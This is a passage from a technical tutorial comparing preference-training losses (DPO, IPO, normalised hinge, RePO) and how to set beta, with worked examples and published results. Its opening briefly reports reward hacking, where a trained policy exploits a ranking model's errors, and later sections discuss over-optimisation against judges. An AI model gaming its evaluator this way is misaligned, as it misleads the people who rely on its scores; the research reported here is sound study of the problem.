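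The plain hinge scored worst throughout when PaLM 2-L was the judge. On the human comparisons from Reddit, however, the ranking model scored it above the log-sigmoid, by 86.9% to 84.4%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the ranking model's errors. Another reward model, built on PaLM 2-S, also scored the plain hinge higher, but it was trained on the same human comparisons and may have made similar errors. On the dialogues, all three judges ranked the plain hinge last when the training data were human comparisons.

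For each normalised loss, human raters compared outputs from models trained on the three sources of pairs. On Reddit, they chose the RSO model's summary 48% of the time with the log-sigmoid and 46% with the normalised hinge. They chose the summary from the model trained on human comparisons 21% of the time with both losses, and the one from the model trained on the fine-tuned model's samples 10% and 11% of the time, respectively. Like PaLM 2-L, the raters ranked RSO first, but they ranked human comparisons above the fine-tuned model's samples, the reverse of PaLM 2-L's order. They did not compare the two losses side by side.

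The log-sigmoid's small lead did not hold consistently when Liu and colleagues applied the summarisation models to a new task, news articles. With RSO samples, the normalised hinge won 42.2% of comparisons and the log-sigmoid 39.7%. With human comparisons, the log-sigmoid was ahead again, by 37.4% to 33.9%.

Two later experiments also found no clear winner. In *BPO*, Xu and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on Reddit summaries with three random seeds, using a reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. With pairs sampled once, before training, the win rates were 74.0% for the normalised hinge, 72.0% for DPO and 68.5% for IPO. With pairs sampled from the current policy at every step, they rose to 82.6% for the normalised hinge, 77.2% for DPO and 83.7% for IPO, which went from last to first. Yao and colleagues tested a 0.5-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval, where the normalised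 hinge scored 34.6% and DPO 34.4%. The length-corrected scores were 16.4% and 15.0%, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and the model had scored 16.4% before preference training.

These comparisons also bear on whether DPO needs the exact shape of the sigmoid, which Rafailov and colleagues' samples left open. The normalised hinge gives each pair the same weight until the pair reaches the margin, then stops pushing it further apart. Its results are close enough to DPO's to suggest that most of the benefit comes from stopping rather than from grading the weight.

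### RePO and the return of the plain hinge

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, went back to a hinge without a reference model. They began with SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO that replaces $\rho$ with the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token:

$$M = \frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

SimPO's loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta(M - \gamma))$, where $\gamma$ is a target margin. RePO's loss is $\max(0, \gamma - M)$, which has no $\beta$. Unlike the SLiC-HF loss, RePO's loss averages over tokens and has no cross-entropy term.

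If the responses in the running example have 30 and 20 tokens, $M$ is $-42/30 + 50/20 = 1.1$. It was already 0.9 under the reference model, so with $\gamma = 0.5$, the recommended default, this pair would have no loss even before training. Pairs with no loss are common. In one run with $\gamma = 0.4$, 48% of the pairs were past the margin at step 200 and 58% at step 400. Wu and colleagues regard this as useful filtering that prevents over-optimisation.

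They make two theoretical claims for the loss. One is that SimPO's gradient converges to RePO's as $\beta$ goes to infinity. Taken literally, this is false, because SimPO's gradient contains a factor of $\beta$ and grows without limit on pairs below the margin. Their proof relies on the Adam optimiser to cancel that factor. Dividing the loss by $\beta$ is cleaner, and *Preference Goal Tuning* (2024) does this for DPO with the inequality

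$$0 \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{-\beta z}\big) - \max(0, -z) \;\le\; \frac{\log 2}{\beta}$$

Setting $z = M - \gamma$ gives the result for SimPO, and setting $z = \rho$ shows that DPO approaches a hinge with a margin of zero. At $\beta = 10$, which Wu and colleagues used for SimPO in several experiments, the rescaled SimPO loss is within 0.07 of RePO's, so RePO changes little for a developer who already runs SimPO with a large $\beta$.

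Wu and colleagues also claim that minimising the hinge loss minimises the 0–1 loss, which counts the pairs that fall short of the margin. They reason from the fact that, on a bounded interval, a suitably scaled hinge is the highest convex function that never exceeds the 0–1 loss. Their conclusion is true for a single pair but not for a dataset whose pairs share parameters. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, and $M$ equals $\theta$ for two pairs and $-10\theta$ for a third, with $\gamma = 0.5$. At $\theta = 0.5$, two pairs meet the margin, which is the most possible, and the total hinge loss is 5.5. At $\theta = -0.05$, only the third pair meets the margin, but the total hinge loss is lower, at 1.1.

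The experimental results provide better support. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The two Llama rows differ in which reward model ranked the training responses.

| Model | SLiC-HF | DPO | SimPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.1% | 20.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.9% | 40.2% | 43.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, stronger reward model | 33.9% | 48.2% | 55.6% | 57.7% |
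| Gemma 2 9B | 65.1% | 70.4% | 72.4% | 73.6% |

RePO leads SimPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points, and Wu and colleagues give no error bars. Most of these leads are about the size of the noise that Yao and colleagues measured on the first version of AlpacaEval. The claim that RePO has only one setting to tune also needs qualifying, because Wu and colleagues searched over learning rates too, and the score was sensitive to $\gamma$, with the best values between 0.4 and 0.6.

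RePO and SLiC-HF both use a hinge loss, so the hinge itself cannot explain why RePO scores 6 to 24 points higher. The difference must come from averaging over tokens, dropping the cross-entropy term or tuning.

The results on mathematics were mixed. The Llama model solved 68.7% of the school problems in the GSM8K test before preference training. In the first Llama setting, it solved 66.5% after RePO, 50.7% after SimPO and 49.8% after DPO. With the stronger reward model, the order reversed, and it solved 69.4% after RePO, 71.3% after SimPO and 73.0% after DPO.

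Wu and colleagues also applied their hinge to DPO's $\rho$, which gives the normalised hinge of 2023 with an adjustable margin. Comparing this with DPO isolates the effect of the outer loss better than the comparison with SimPO. The length-corrected win rate rose from 48.2% to 50.3% for Llama 3 (with the stronger reward model) and from 70.4% to 73.8% for Gemma 2. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, the win rate rose from 35.2% to 38.2% for Llama 3 and from 58.8% to 64.2% for Gemma 2. Liu and colleagues had found the log-sigmoid slightly better, though with a much smaller model and a fixed margin of 20. The newer results make a reasonable case for trying the hinge, but they need repeating with several seeds.

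The hybrid RePO++ weights pairs below the margin as the log-sigmoid does and ignores pairs above it. It beats the simple hinge on six of the twelve scores in Wu and colleagues' table, which covers two models and two starting losses with three scores for each combination, although they describe it as superior in most scenarios. On these scores, giving more weight to the harder pairs made no consistent difference once the well-separated pairs had dropped out.

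## Choosing among the three losses and setting β

DPO, IPO and the normalised hinge each minimise an average of $f(\beta\rho)$ over the recorded pairs, with a different function $f$ for each. Tang and colleagues list six candidates for $f$, three of which did not correspond to any preference-training method at the time.

| Loss | $f(z)$ | Slope at 0 | Curvature at 0 | Slope at large $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
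| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | −1/2 | 1/4 | negative, shrinking to 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | $(z-1)^2$ | −2 | 2 | positive, growing |
| Hinge (normalised SLiC) | $\max(0, 1-z)$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | $e^{-z}$ | −1 | 1 | negative, shrinking to 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0, 1-z)^2$ | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{z})^2$ | −1/4 | 1/8 | negative, shrinking to 0 |

In this form, IPO's $\beta$ is twice the $\tau$ of the IPO paper. The Savage loss is not convex, although Tang and colleagues describe all six functions as convex. It stays between 0 and 1 over the whole real line, where a bounded convex function must be constant.

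By an equivalence theorem for all losses of this form, choosing an outer loss for the policy amounts to choosing how one would have fitted the reward model.

Tang and colleagues also require $f$ to slope downwards at zero, because the theorem alone does not ensure that the loss favours the right response. Suppose a share $p$ of the labels on a pair favours the first response. The average loss on the pair is $p f(z) + (1-p) f(-z)$, and its derivative at $z = 0$ is $(2p-1) f'(0)$. If $p$ is above one half and $f'(0)$ is negative, the loss falls as $z$ rises from zero. For a convex $f$, any minimum must then lie at a positive $z$, so the policy moves towards the response the majority prefers. This reasoning assumes that each pair's $z$ can vary independently. When several responses to a prompt appear in different pairs, minimising the overall loss can go against the majority on a particular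 pair, as the earlier win-rate examples showed.

### The optimum for a single pair

The three losses agree on the direction but not on the distance. For an isolated pair in which the first response wins a share $p$ of the labels, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

$$\rho_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \rho_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \frac{2p-1}{2\tau}$$

The hinge has a corner, so we find its minimum by checking each side separately. Between $-1/\beta$ and $1/\beta$, the average loss is $1 - (2p-1)\beta\rho$, which falls as $\rho$ rises if $p$ is above one half. Above $1/\beta$, the loss is $(1-p)(1+\beta\rho)$, which rises unless $p = 1$. So the minimum is at $\rho = 1/\beta$ when $p$ is strictly between one half and 1.

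With $\beta = \tau = 0.1$, the minimising score differences are as follows.

| Share of labels for the first response | DPO | IPO | Normalised hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1 | no finite minimum | 5.0 | any value from 10 up |

DPO fits the log-odds of the preference. IPO fits a bounded measure of preference strength, so 99% agreement and full agreement lead to almost the same policy. The hinge loss fits only which response the majority prefers. With β = 0.1 and a 60% majority, the hinge loss multiplies the odds of the preferred response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, while DPO multiplies them by 58 and IPO by 2.7.

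Wrong labels move these optima by different amounts. Suppose everyone prefers the first response but 10% of the labels are reversed. DPO's optimum falls from infinity to 22 and IPO's from 5 to 4, while the hinge's stays at 10. The hinge's optimum depends only on which response the majority of labels favour, so random errors that leave the majority intact don't affect it, but it is also the same for a narrow preference as for an overwhelming one.

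With one label per pair, every recorded pair falls in the last row of the table. The other rows still matter because a network generalises across similar pairs. If it gives roughly the same $\rho$ to a hundred similar pairs, and 80 of their labels favour the same kind of answer, their shared optimum is closer to the second row. A large model follows this pattern less closely the more it memorises individual pairs.

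### Why β and the learning rate do not transfer

The slope of each loss with respect to $\rho$ determines how strongly a pair influences an update. The next table uses $\beta = \tau = 0.1$ and IPO's squared error without the extra factor of $\tau$.

| $\rho$ | DPO | Normalised hinge | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.050 | −0.100 | −10 |
| 5 | −0.038 | −0.100 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.027 | −0.100 just below, 0 just above | +10 |

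Before the first update, $\rho$ is zero for every pair, so the three gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length, with a ratio of 1 : 2 : 200 for DPO, SLiC and IPO. Under plain gradient descent, IPO's first step would therefore be 200 times as long as DPO's at the same learning rate, but AdamW largely cancels such constant factors.

Later updates differ because the pairs' margins spread out, and rescaling the gradient cannot make the three columns of the table agree. A developer who changes the loss therefore has to choose a new $\beta$, and usually a new learning rate too.

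In all three losses, the weight on a pair also does not depend on whether the policy already ranks it correctly, a limitation that Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) point out for DPO in *AMaPO*. If the reference model favours the chosen response by 20 in log-probability in one pair and the rejected response by 20 in another, both pairs start with a DPO weight of 0.5. Once $\rho$ reaches 10 for both, each has a weight of 0.27 at $\beta = 0.1$, although the policy still favours the rejected response in the second pair by 10. Deng and colleagues call the continued training on the first pair overfitting and the weak correction of the second underfitting. Their method uses a margin that is large for wrongly ranked pairs and zero for correctly ranked ones.

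The same holds for IPO and the normalised hinge, since they too depend only on $\rho$. Whether this is a defect depends on the goal. The optimum of the KL-regularised objective can rank a pair wrongly when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, as in the three-response example at $\beta = 2$. If the developer wants the policy to rank as many pairs correctly as possible, they need to replace $\rho$, not just the outer loss.

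### How the losses keep the policy near the reference model

None of the three losses contains a KL divergence. Tang and colleagues give one explanation of the losses' regularising effect for small score differences and another for large ones.

For small $\rho$, a second-order expansion around zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta\rho)\big] \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] + \frac{f''(0)\,\beta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$$

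Since $f'(0)$ is negative, minimising the first-order term raises the average score difference. The second-order term penalises its square and so holds the policy near the reference model on the recorded responses. Completing the square turns the expression into a squared loss of the IPO form, with the coefficient

$$\beta' = \frac{f''(0)}{|f'(0)|}\,\beta$$

For the logistic loss this ratio is one half. Near the start of training, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ therefore resembles IPO with a target of $2/\beta = 20$, which means $\tau = 0.025$. In general, the IPO setting closest to a given DPO run is $\tau = \beta/4$. The approximation is still good at $\rho = 10$, where it gives a slope of −0.025, compared with DPO's true slope of −0.027.

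The hinge has no curvature at zero, so for it the expansion contains no penalty at all.

For large $\rho$, the last column of the first table matters more, because it shows whether a loss keeps pushing a well-separated pair apart. Tang and colleagues compared the losses on the three-action bandit from the IPO paper. At $\beta = 1$, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses converged to a policy that always picks the best action, $a$. With the other three losses, the policy stayed closer to the uniform reference. Solving for their end points puts the probability of $a$ at 0.56 under the squared loss and 0.67 under the hinge and truncated quadratic losses.

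Tang and colleagues add that people's preferences are almost never deterministic, so they expect losses that keep decreasing as the margin grows to behave reasonably well in practice. They are right about people's preferences, but a dataset with a single label per pair makes each preference look deterministic.

The expansion implies that the exponential loss should regularise as strongly as the squared loss, because both have a ratio of 1, but the exponential loss's slope at large $\rho$ implies that it should behave like DPO. Experiments on summaries can distinguish between these predictions.

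### Six losses on the same summaries

Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the Reddit summaries and used it to relabel the whole dataset. They then trained small T5X policies on the new labels with each of the six losses and had the same model judge the results. This rules out a mismatch between the judge's preferences and those in the training data, but it also means that the results measure agreement with a model, not with people.

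Each run lasted 20,000 steps at a constant learning rate of $10^{-5}$ or $3 \times 10^{-5}$, and $\beta$ ranged from about 0.01 to 100. Every 2,000 steps, the judge compared the policy's summaries of 256 training-set posts with those of a strong fixed opponent trained against the same judge using online IPO.

For all six losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point increased, and the six curves nearly coincided. A sample of 256 posts has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the experiment could not have detected a small advantage for one loss.

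The best $\beta$ differed between losses. Tang and colleagues measured performance at each $\beta$ by the 90th percentile of the win rates over the run. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best at a $\beta$ of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. The figure for DPO is uncertain, because elsewhere they put its best $\beta$ at about 1. With $\beta = 0.01$, DPO soon moved so far from the starting model that its summaries got worse, and with $\beta = 100$ it stayed too close to that model to reach peak performance.

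When $\beta$ was large, the policies trained with the squared and truncated quadratic losses stayed closest to the starting model. Those trained with the hinge loss moved further, and those trained with the exponential, logistic (DPO) and Savage losses moved furthest. The exponential loss behaved like DPO, so its slope at large $\rho$ predicted its behaviour better than its curvature at zero did. The hinge loss kept the policy closer to the starting model than DPO did, despite having no curvature at zero.

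The squared and truncated quadratic losses differ only above the target, where the squared loss pulls $\rho$ back and the truncated loss does not. Their similar results suggest that IPO's penalty for overshooting contributes little in this setting, and that most of its regularising effect comes from the gradient shrinking as $\rho$ rises toward the target.

In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels, and PaLM 2 compared 2,000 summaries with those of the supervised starting model. All the losses now did best at a $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1 and did much worse when $\beta$ was large. Their peak win rates were similar, and direct comparisons at $\beta = 0.1$ came out roughly even, so choosing $\beta$ well mattered more than choosing the loss. The best $\beta$ differed by up to a factor of ten or more between the two experiments, even though both used the same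 posts.

### Over-optimisation within a single epoch

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether the over-optimisation seen in RLHF also occurs with DPO, IPO and the normalised hinge loss, which they call SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of $\beta$ for each loss and model size. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

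With all three losses, lowering $\beta$ let the policy move further from the reference model, which at first raised the win rate and then reduced it. With a low $\beta$, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of the epoch and then got worse. At the batch size of 128, a quarter of an epoch is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150.

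Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning against a reward model:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and the curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but do not clearly favour this formula over the quadratic in $d$.

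Longer answers alone do not explain the decline. Adding a length penalty to DPO changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate, but the win rate still fell once the policy had moved far enough from the reference model. The pattern also appeared for DPO and the hinge loss with Gemma 2 2B on the Anthropic dialogues.

Model size made a large difference. The 1B model moved furthest from the reference model at the same settings, won least often and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The 6.9B model reached higher win rates and was less prone to decline.

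DPO and the hinge loss performed similarly, while IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model at the same $\beta$ and was less prone to over-optimisation. With the 6.9B model, IPO showed little or no decline. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues connect this to the IPO paper's argument that DPO does not enforce the KL constraint effectively.

Part of IPO's advantage probably comes from how $\beta$ is scaled. The IPO runs used the form $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$, in which $\beta$ restrains the policy about as much as $2\beta$ does in DPO, by the expansion above. IPO should therefore stay closer to the reference model at the same $\beta$, even if neither loss is better at its own best setting. All the runs also shared one learning rate. The result still shows that IPO is the safer choice for someone who uses this form without tuning $\beta$.

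Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted which run would win most often. A developer therefore has to compare generated answers to choose $\beta$ or the stopping point.

### Comparisons with tuned settings

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned each method separately before comparing them. They tested eight losses, including DPO and IPO but not the hinge loss, on summaries, chat and mathematics. In the Llama experiments, they tried six coefficients and three learning rates for both DPO and IPO, so each method had 18 runs per dataset. The main experiments took about 651 GPU-days. The table gives the best result for each loss, with $\tau$ as in the IPO paper.

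| Model and task | DPO | IPO | Best $\beta$ for DPO | Best $\tau$ for IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries, wins judged by GPT-4o | 91.2% | 91.4% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard after training on UltraFeedback | 19.0% | 19.1% | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, average of six mathematics tests | 30.2% | 30.0% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, average of six mathematics tests | 32.8% | 32.3% | 0.05 | 0.005 |

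The largest gap between the two losses is half a point, on a test where repeated sampling alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.3. On another model, Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest length-corrected AlpacaEval score of all eight methods, but it did not lead on the other measures. These results give no reason to prefer either loss once both are tuned.

The best coefficients, by contrast, differed by a factor of 2 to 10 across these four settings and two more chat experiments, with IPO's $\tau$ always smaller than DPO's $\beta$. The expansion around zero predicts a factor of 4. A developer who sets both coefficients to 0.1 will usually restrain the IPO model much more than the DPO model.

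Even these grids may have missed some optima. DPO's best learning rate for the Llama 3.1 8B chat model was $10^{-6}$, the highest that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried, and its best rate for Mistral 7B was $3 \times 10^{-7}$, the lowest.

The gain from tuning $\beta$ is clearest for two other losses, ORPO and ASFT. Both use the odds of a response instead of the ratio of its probability to its probability under a reference model, and their original versions have no $\beta$. Adding and tuning a $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate on the Reddit summaries by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. On AlpacaEval 2, with the 8B model, the gains were 8.3 points for ASFT and 3.5 for ORPO. Each gain is several times the largest difference between DPO and IPO in the table.

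Gorbatovski and colleagues did find that it mattered whether a loss was pairwise or pointwise. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, IPO and ORPO, depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Pointwise losses also push each score towards its own target, even if the difference is already large enough. With the 8B model, pairwise losses did better as a group on every chat measure. A random split of the eight methods into two groups of four would have a 1 in 70 chance of separating them this clearly. With the 3B model, the results were mixed.

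Their explanation is that a pointwise loss uses some of the model's capacity to raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together, which does not improve the ranking. The normalised hinge is also pairwise, so if they are right, it should perform like DPO and IPO. This is an inference, but it agrees with the summarisation results of both Tang and colleagues and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, and with the small and inconsistent gaps in the SLiC comparisons described earlier.

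The very small coefficients may also explain why the tuned losses perform alike. At $\beta = 0.003$, a pair with a score difference of 100 still has 85% of its initial weight under DPO. Under IPO with $\tau = 0.001$, the target is 500, and the same pair has 80% of its initial weight. A hinge with $\beta = 0.003$ would still give the pair its full weight, because 100 is below the margin of 333. If most score differences stayed below 100 in these runs, all three losses were close to linear, and their different shapes had little effect. The small learning rate and the single epoch (about 480 updates) would then have limited the policy's movement more than $\beta$ did.

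This would also help explain why the best $\beta$ was so much larger in the first experiment of Tang and colleagues. Their policies trained for 20,000 steps at higher learning rates, so the loss itself had to keep them close to the reference policy. The two studies also differ in model, optimiser and task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### How other studies set β

Many published comparisons tune less. *GAW-PO* (2026), which introduces a way of weighting tokens, sets $\tau = 0.1$ for its IPO baseline because DPO's $\beta$ is 0.1 and the IPO paper has no recipe for language models. If the paper sums log-probabilities, the target is a score difference of 5 for the whole response, while the best targets Gorbatovski and colleagues found ranged from 10 to 500. An IPO baseline at this setting may barely move from its starting point, so beating it would be weak evidence about the loss.

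*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) sets $\beta$ to 5 for DPO, following Olmo 3, and to 0.1 for IPO. If both runs used per-token averages, DPO would reach an implied preference of 90% at an average log-ratio difference of 0.44, while IPO's target for the same difference would be 5. The IPO settings also include a coefficient named after CPO, a method without a reference model, so the loss may differ from the original IPO loss in other ways.

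A search in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) is a more useful example to follow. For each model, it tries three values of $\beta$ for DPO, spaced by factors of about three, with three learning rates. The values of $\beta$ run from 0.01 to 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 0.03 to 0.3 for Mistral 7B Instruct and an OLMo 7B model. The range of learning rates for Mistral is about three times lower than for the other two. Many developers can manage nine runs per model, but these grids don't go as low as the $\beta$ values of 0.003 and 0.005 that worked best for Gorbatovski and colleagues on similar base models. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) uses a $\beta$ of 0.01 for both Mistral and Llama 3 8B.

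In some tasks $\beta$ matters little. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong one as the rejected response. A $\beta$ of 0.2 worked best, but changing $\beta$ or the learning rate made only a modest difference. Nine epochs of earlier supervised training on the task probably left DPO little to improve.

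That study attributes the slightly worse results at a larger $\beta$ to overly aggressive updates. But a larger $\beta$ should have the opposite effect, keeping the policy closer to the reference model. A simpler explanation would be that a large $\beta$ stopped the updates too early.

The original SLiC-HF loss needs a wider hyperparameter search than DPO or IPO because it has two settings, $\delta$ and $\lambda$, whereas they have one each, as *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) notes in its list of baselines.

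### Sweeping β and picking a loss

The developer should first decide whether to sum log-probabilities or average them over tokens, because this sets the scale of $\beta$. With sums, longer responses may need a smaller $\beta$. The best DPO values for short summaries (0.05) and chat (0.003 to 0.01) fit this pattern, but the best values for mathematics are 0.05 to 0.1 even though worked solutions are also long, so response length alone is not enough to predict $\beta$.

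For DPO with sums, a reasonable first grid is 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, with two or three learning rates for each value, because $\beta$ and the learning rate both affect how far the policy moves in the available steps. If the best run is at the edge of the grid, the developer should extend it in that direction. For IPO, the search can start at a quarter of DPO's best $\beta$. For the normalised hinge, it can start at DPO's best $\beta$, since the hinge and DPO behaved similarly at equal values in the experiments of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues.

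The developer should save several checkpoints from each run, including some from the first quarter of the epoch. They can use each checkpoint to answer held-out prompts, have a judge compare the answers with the starting model's, and plot the win rate against the KL divergence from that model. Losses should be compared at the same KL divergence because the same value of $\beta$ means different things in different losses. If one loss has a higher win rate only at its default $\beta$ and the curves otherwise coincide, the difference came from the choice of $\beta$.

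| Situation | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference pairs, with time to tune | DPO; tune $\beta$ and the learning rate before trying another loss | Evidence: tuned DPO and IPO score almost the same (Gorbatovski and colleagues), and the curves for six losses nearly coincide (Tang and colleagues) |
| No time to tune, and drift is the main worry | IPO in the form $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$ | Evidence from one summarisation dataset and one learning rate (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues) |
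| One label per pair and many passes over the data | IPO, the normalised hinge or DPO with label smoothing | Evidence from bandits for IPO and the hinge; inference for language models |
| Many judges per pair, and the size of the majority matters | DPO, or IPO if near-unanimous pairs should not dominate | Inference from the minimisers |
| Random label errors, but clear majorities | Normalised hinge | Inference from the minimisers |
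| Pairs that differ greatly in how much better the chosen response is | DPO or the normalised hinge, since IPO pulls large differences back to one target | Inference; the truncated quadratic's results suggest that the effect is small |
| First grid for DPO, with summed log-probabilities | $\beta$ from 0.003 to 0.3, in steps of about three | Evidence: contains the best value in all six settings of Gorbatovski and colleagues |
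| First value for IPO | $\tau$ at a quarter of DPO's best $\beta$ | Inference from the expansion; the measured ratios ran from a half to a tenth |
| When to stop | Compare sampled answers from several checkpoints, starting early in the first epoch | Evidence: many runs with a low $\beta$ did best in the first quarter of an epoch |

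## Checking what a low loss can hide

DPO, IPO and the normalised hinge all compute a pair's loss from its score difference $\rho$. Two policies with the same $\rho$ on every recorded pair therefore have the same loss under each method, even if they generate very different text. In the running example, very different policies can have the same score difference of 5.

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Log-ratios | $\rho$ |
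|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −45 | −48 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Running example | −42 | −50 | +3 and −2 | 5 |
| Both responses more likely | −37 | −45 | +8 and +3 | 5 |
| Both responses less likely | −55 | −63 | −10 and −15 | 5 |

With $\beta = \tau = 0.1$, each of the last three policies has a DPO loss of 0.474, a normalised hinge loss of 0.5 and an IPO loss of zero. In the last row, though, training has made the chosen response about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times less likely than under the reference model.

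### When the chosen response becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for runs in which the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses both fall. In the training logs, the reward margin and reward accuracy improve as usual, while the average implicit reward of the chosen responses drops below zero. The drop is easy to overlook because $\beta$ shrinks it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy in the last row gives the chosen response an implicit reward of only −1.

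The fall may be harmless. A response with a log-probability of −45 has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-20}$, so the model would almost never have written exactly that text anyway. The harm depends on whether similar responses have also become less likely, and on what the model writes instead. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

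*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains where the probability goes through what it calls the squeezing effect. At a given position in a rejected response, a gradient step that lowers the log-probability of the recorded token reduces its logit by $\eta(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability and $\eta$ the learning rate. The same step raises every other token's logit by $\eta$ times that token's probability, so the most likely of them gains the most.

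The table shows one such step with $\eta = 1$ for four tokens. In one case the rejected response contains the unlikely token D, and in the other it contains the likely token A.

| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down the unlikely token D lowers its probability by less than 0.01, but raises A's by 0.10, nearly all of which comes from B and C. Pushing down A spreads its lost probability over all the alternatives. Responses that other models wrote tend to be unlikely under the policy, so training on them more often resembles pushing down D.

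DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which should offset some of this. In the small three-response model from the section on computing the loss, the offset was complete, because both pushes acted on the same set of logits and their effects on the third response's logit cancelled. In real text, the two responses have different contexts after their first differing token. From that point, the downward push acts alone at the rejected response's positions, and the shared parameters can carry its effect to the chosen response. Ren and Sutherland caution that with both pushes and many tokens, the squeezing effect can become more complicated than in their analysis of a single position.

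In tests that tracked a range of responses similar to the chosen and rejected ones, none became more likely during DPO. The probability moved to the model's most confident output, which may be why some models repeat phrases after preference training. The fall was worse after longer supervised fine-tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes the effect to the downward updates. According to its theory, these updates enlarge the model's errors fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and an optimiser that seeks flatter regions reduces the effect.

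### Why similar responses make it worse

The three-response model gave each response its own logit. A language model instead computes a token's logit as the inner product of a hidden representation of the context with a vector for that token, so any change to the representation changes every logit. If a DPO step moves only the representation, the logit of any token $z$ changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

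where $W_z$ is the vector for token $z$, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are single-token responses.

Suppose these vectors have a single component that measures agreement, with values of +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the representation in the direction $-1 - (-2) = +1$, towards agreement. If "No" starts with a probability of 0.80 and the other two with 0.10 each, then by the time $\rho$ reaches 2, "No" has fallen to 0.13 and "Never" to 0.002, while "Yes" has risen to 0.87. The DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ has fallen from 0.693 to 0.598, but the model now usually answers "Yes", the opposite of the answer it was trained to prefer.

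Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model on the chosen one-word answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the chosen token's probability at the start of training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen, rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
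|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "Yes" and "No" |
| Gemma 2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "Yes" and "No" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "Sure" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |

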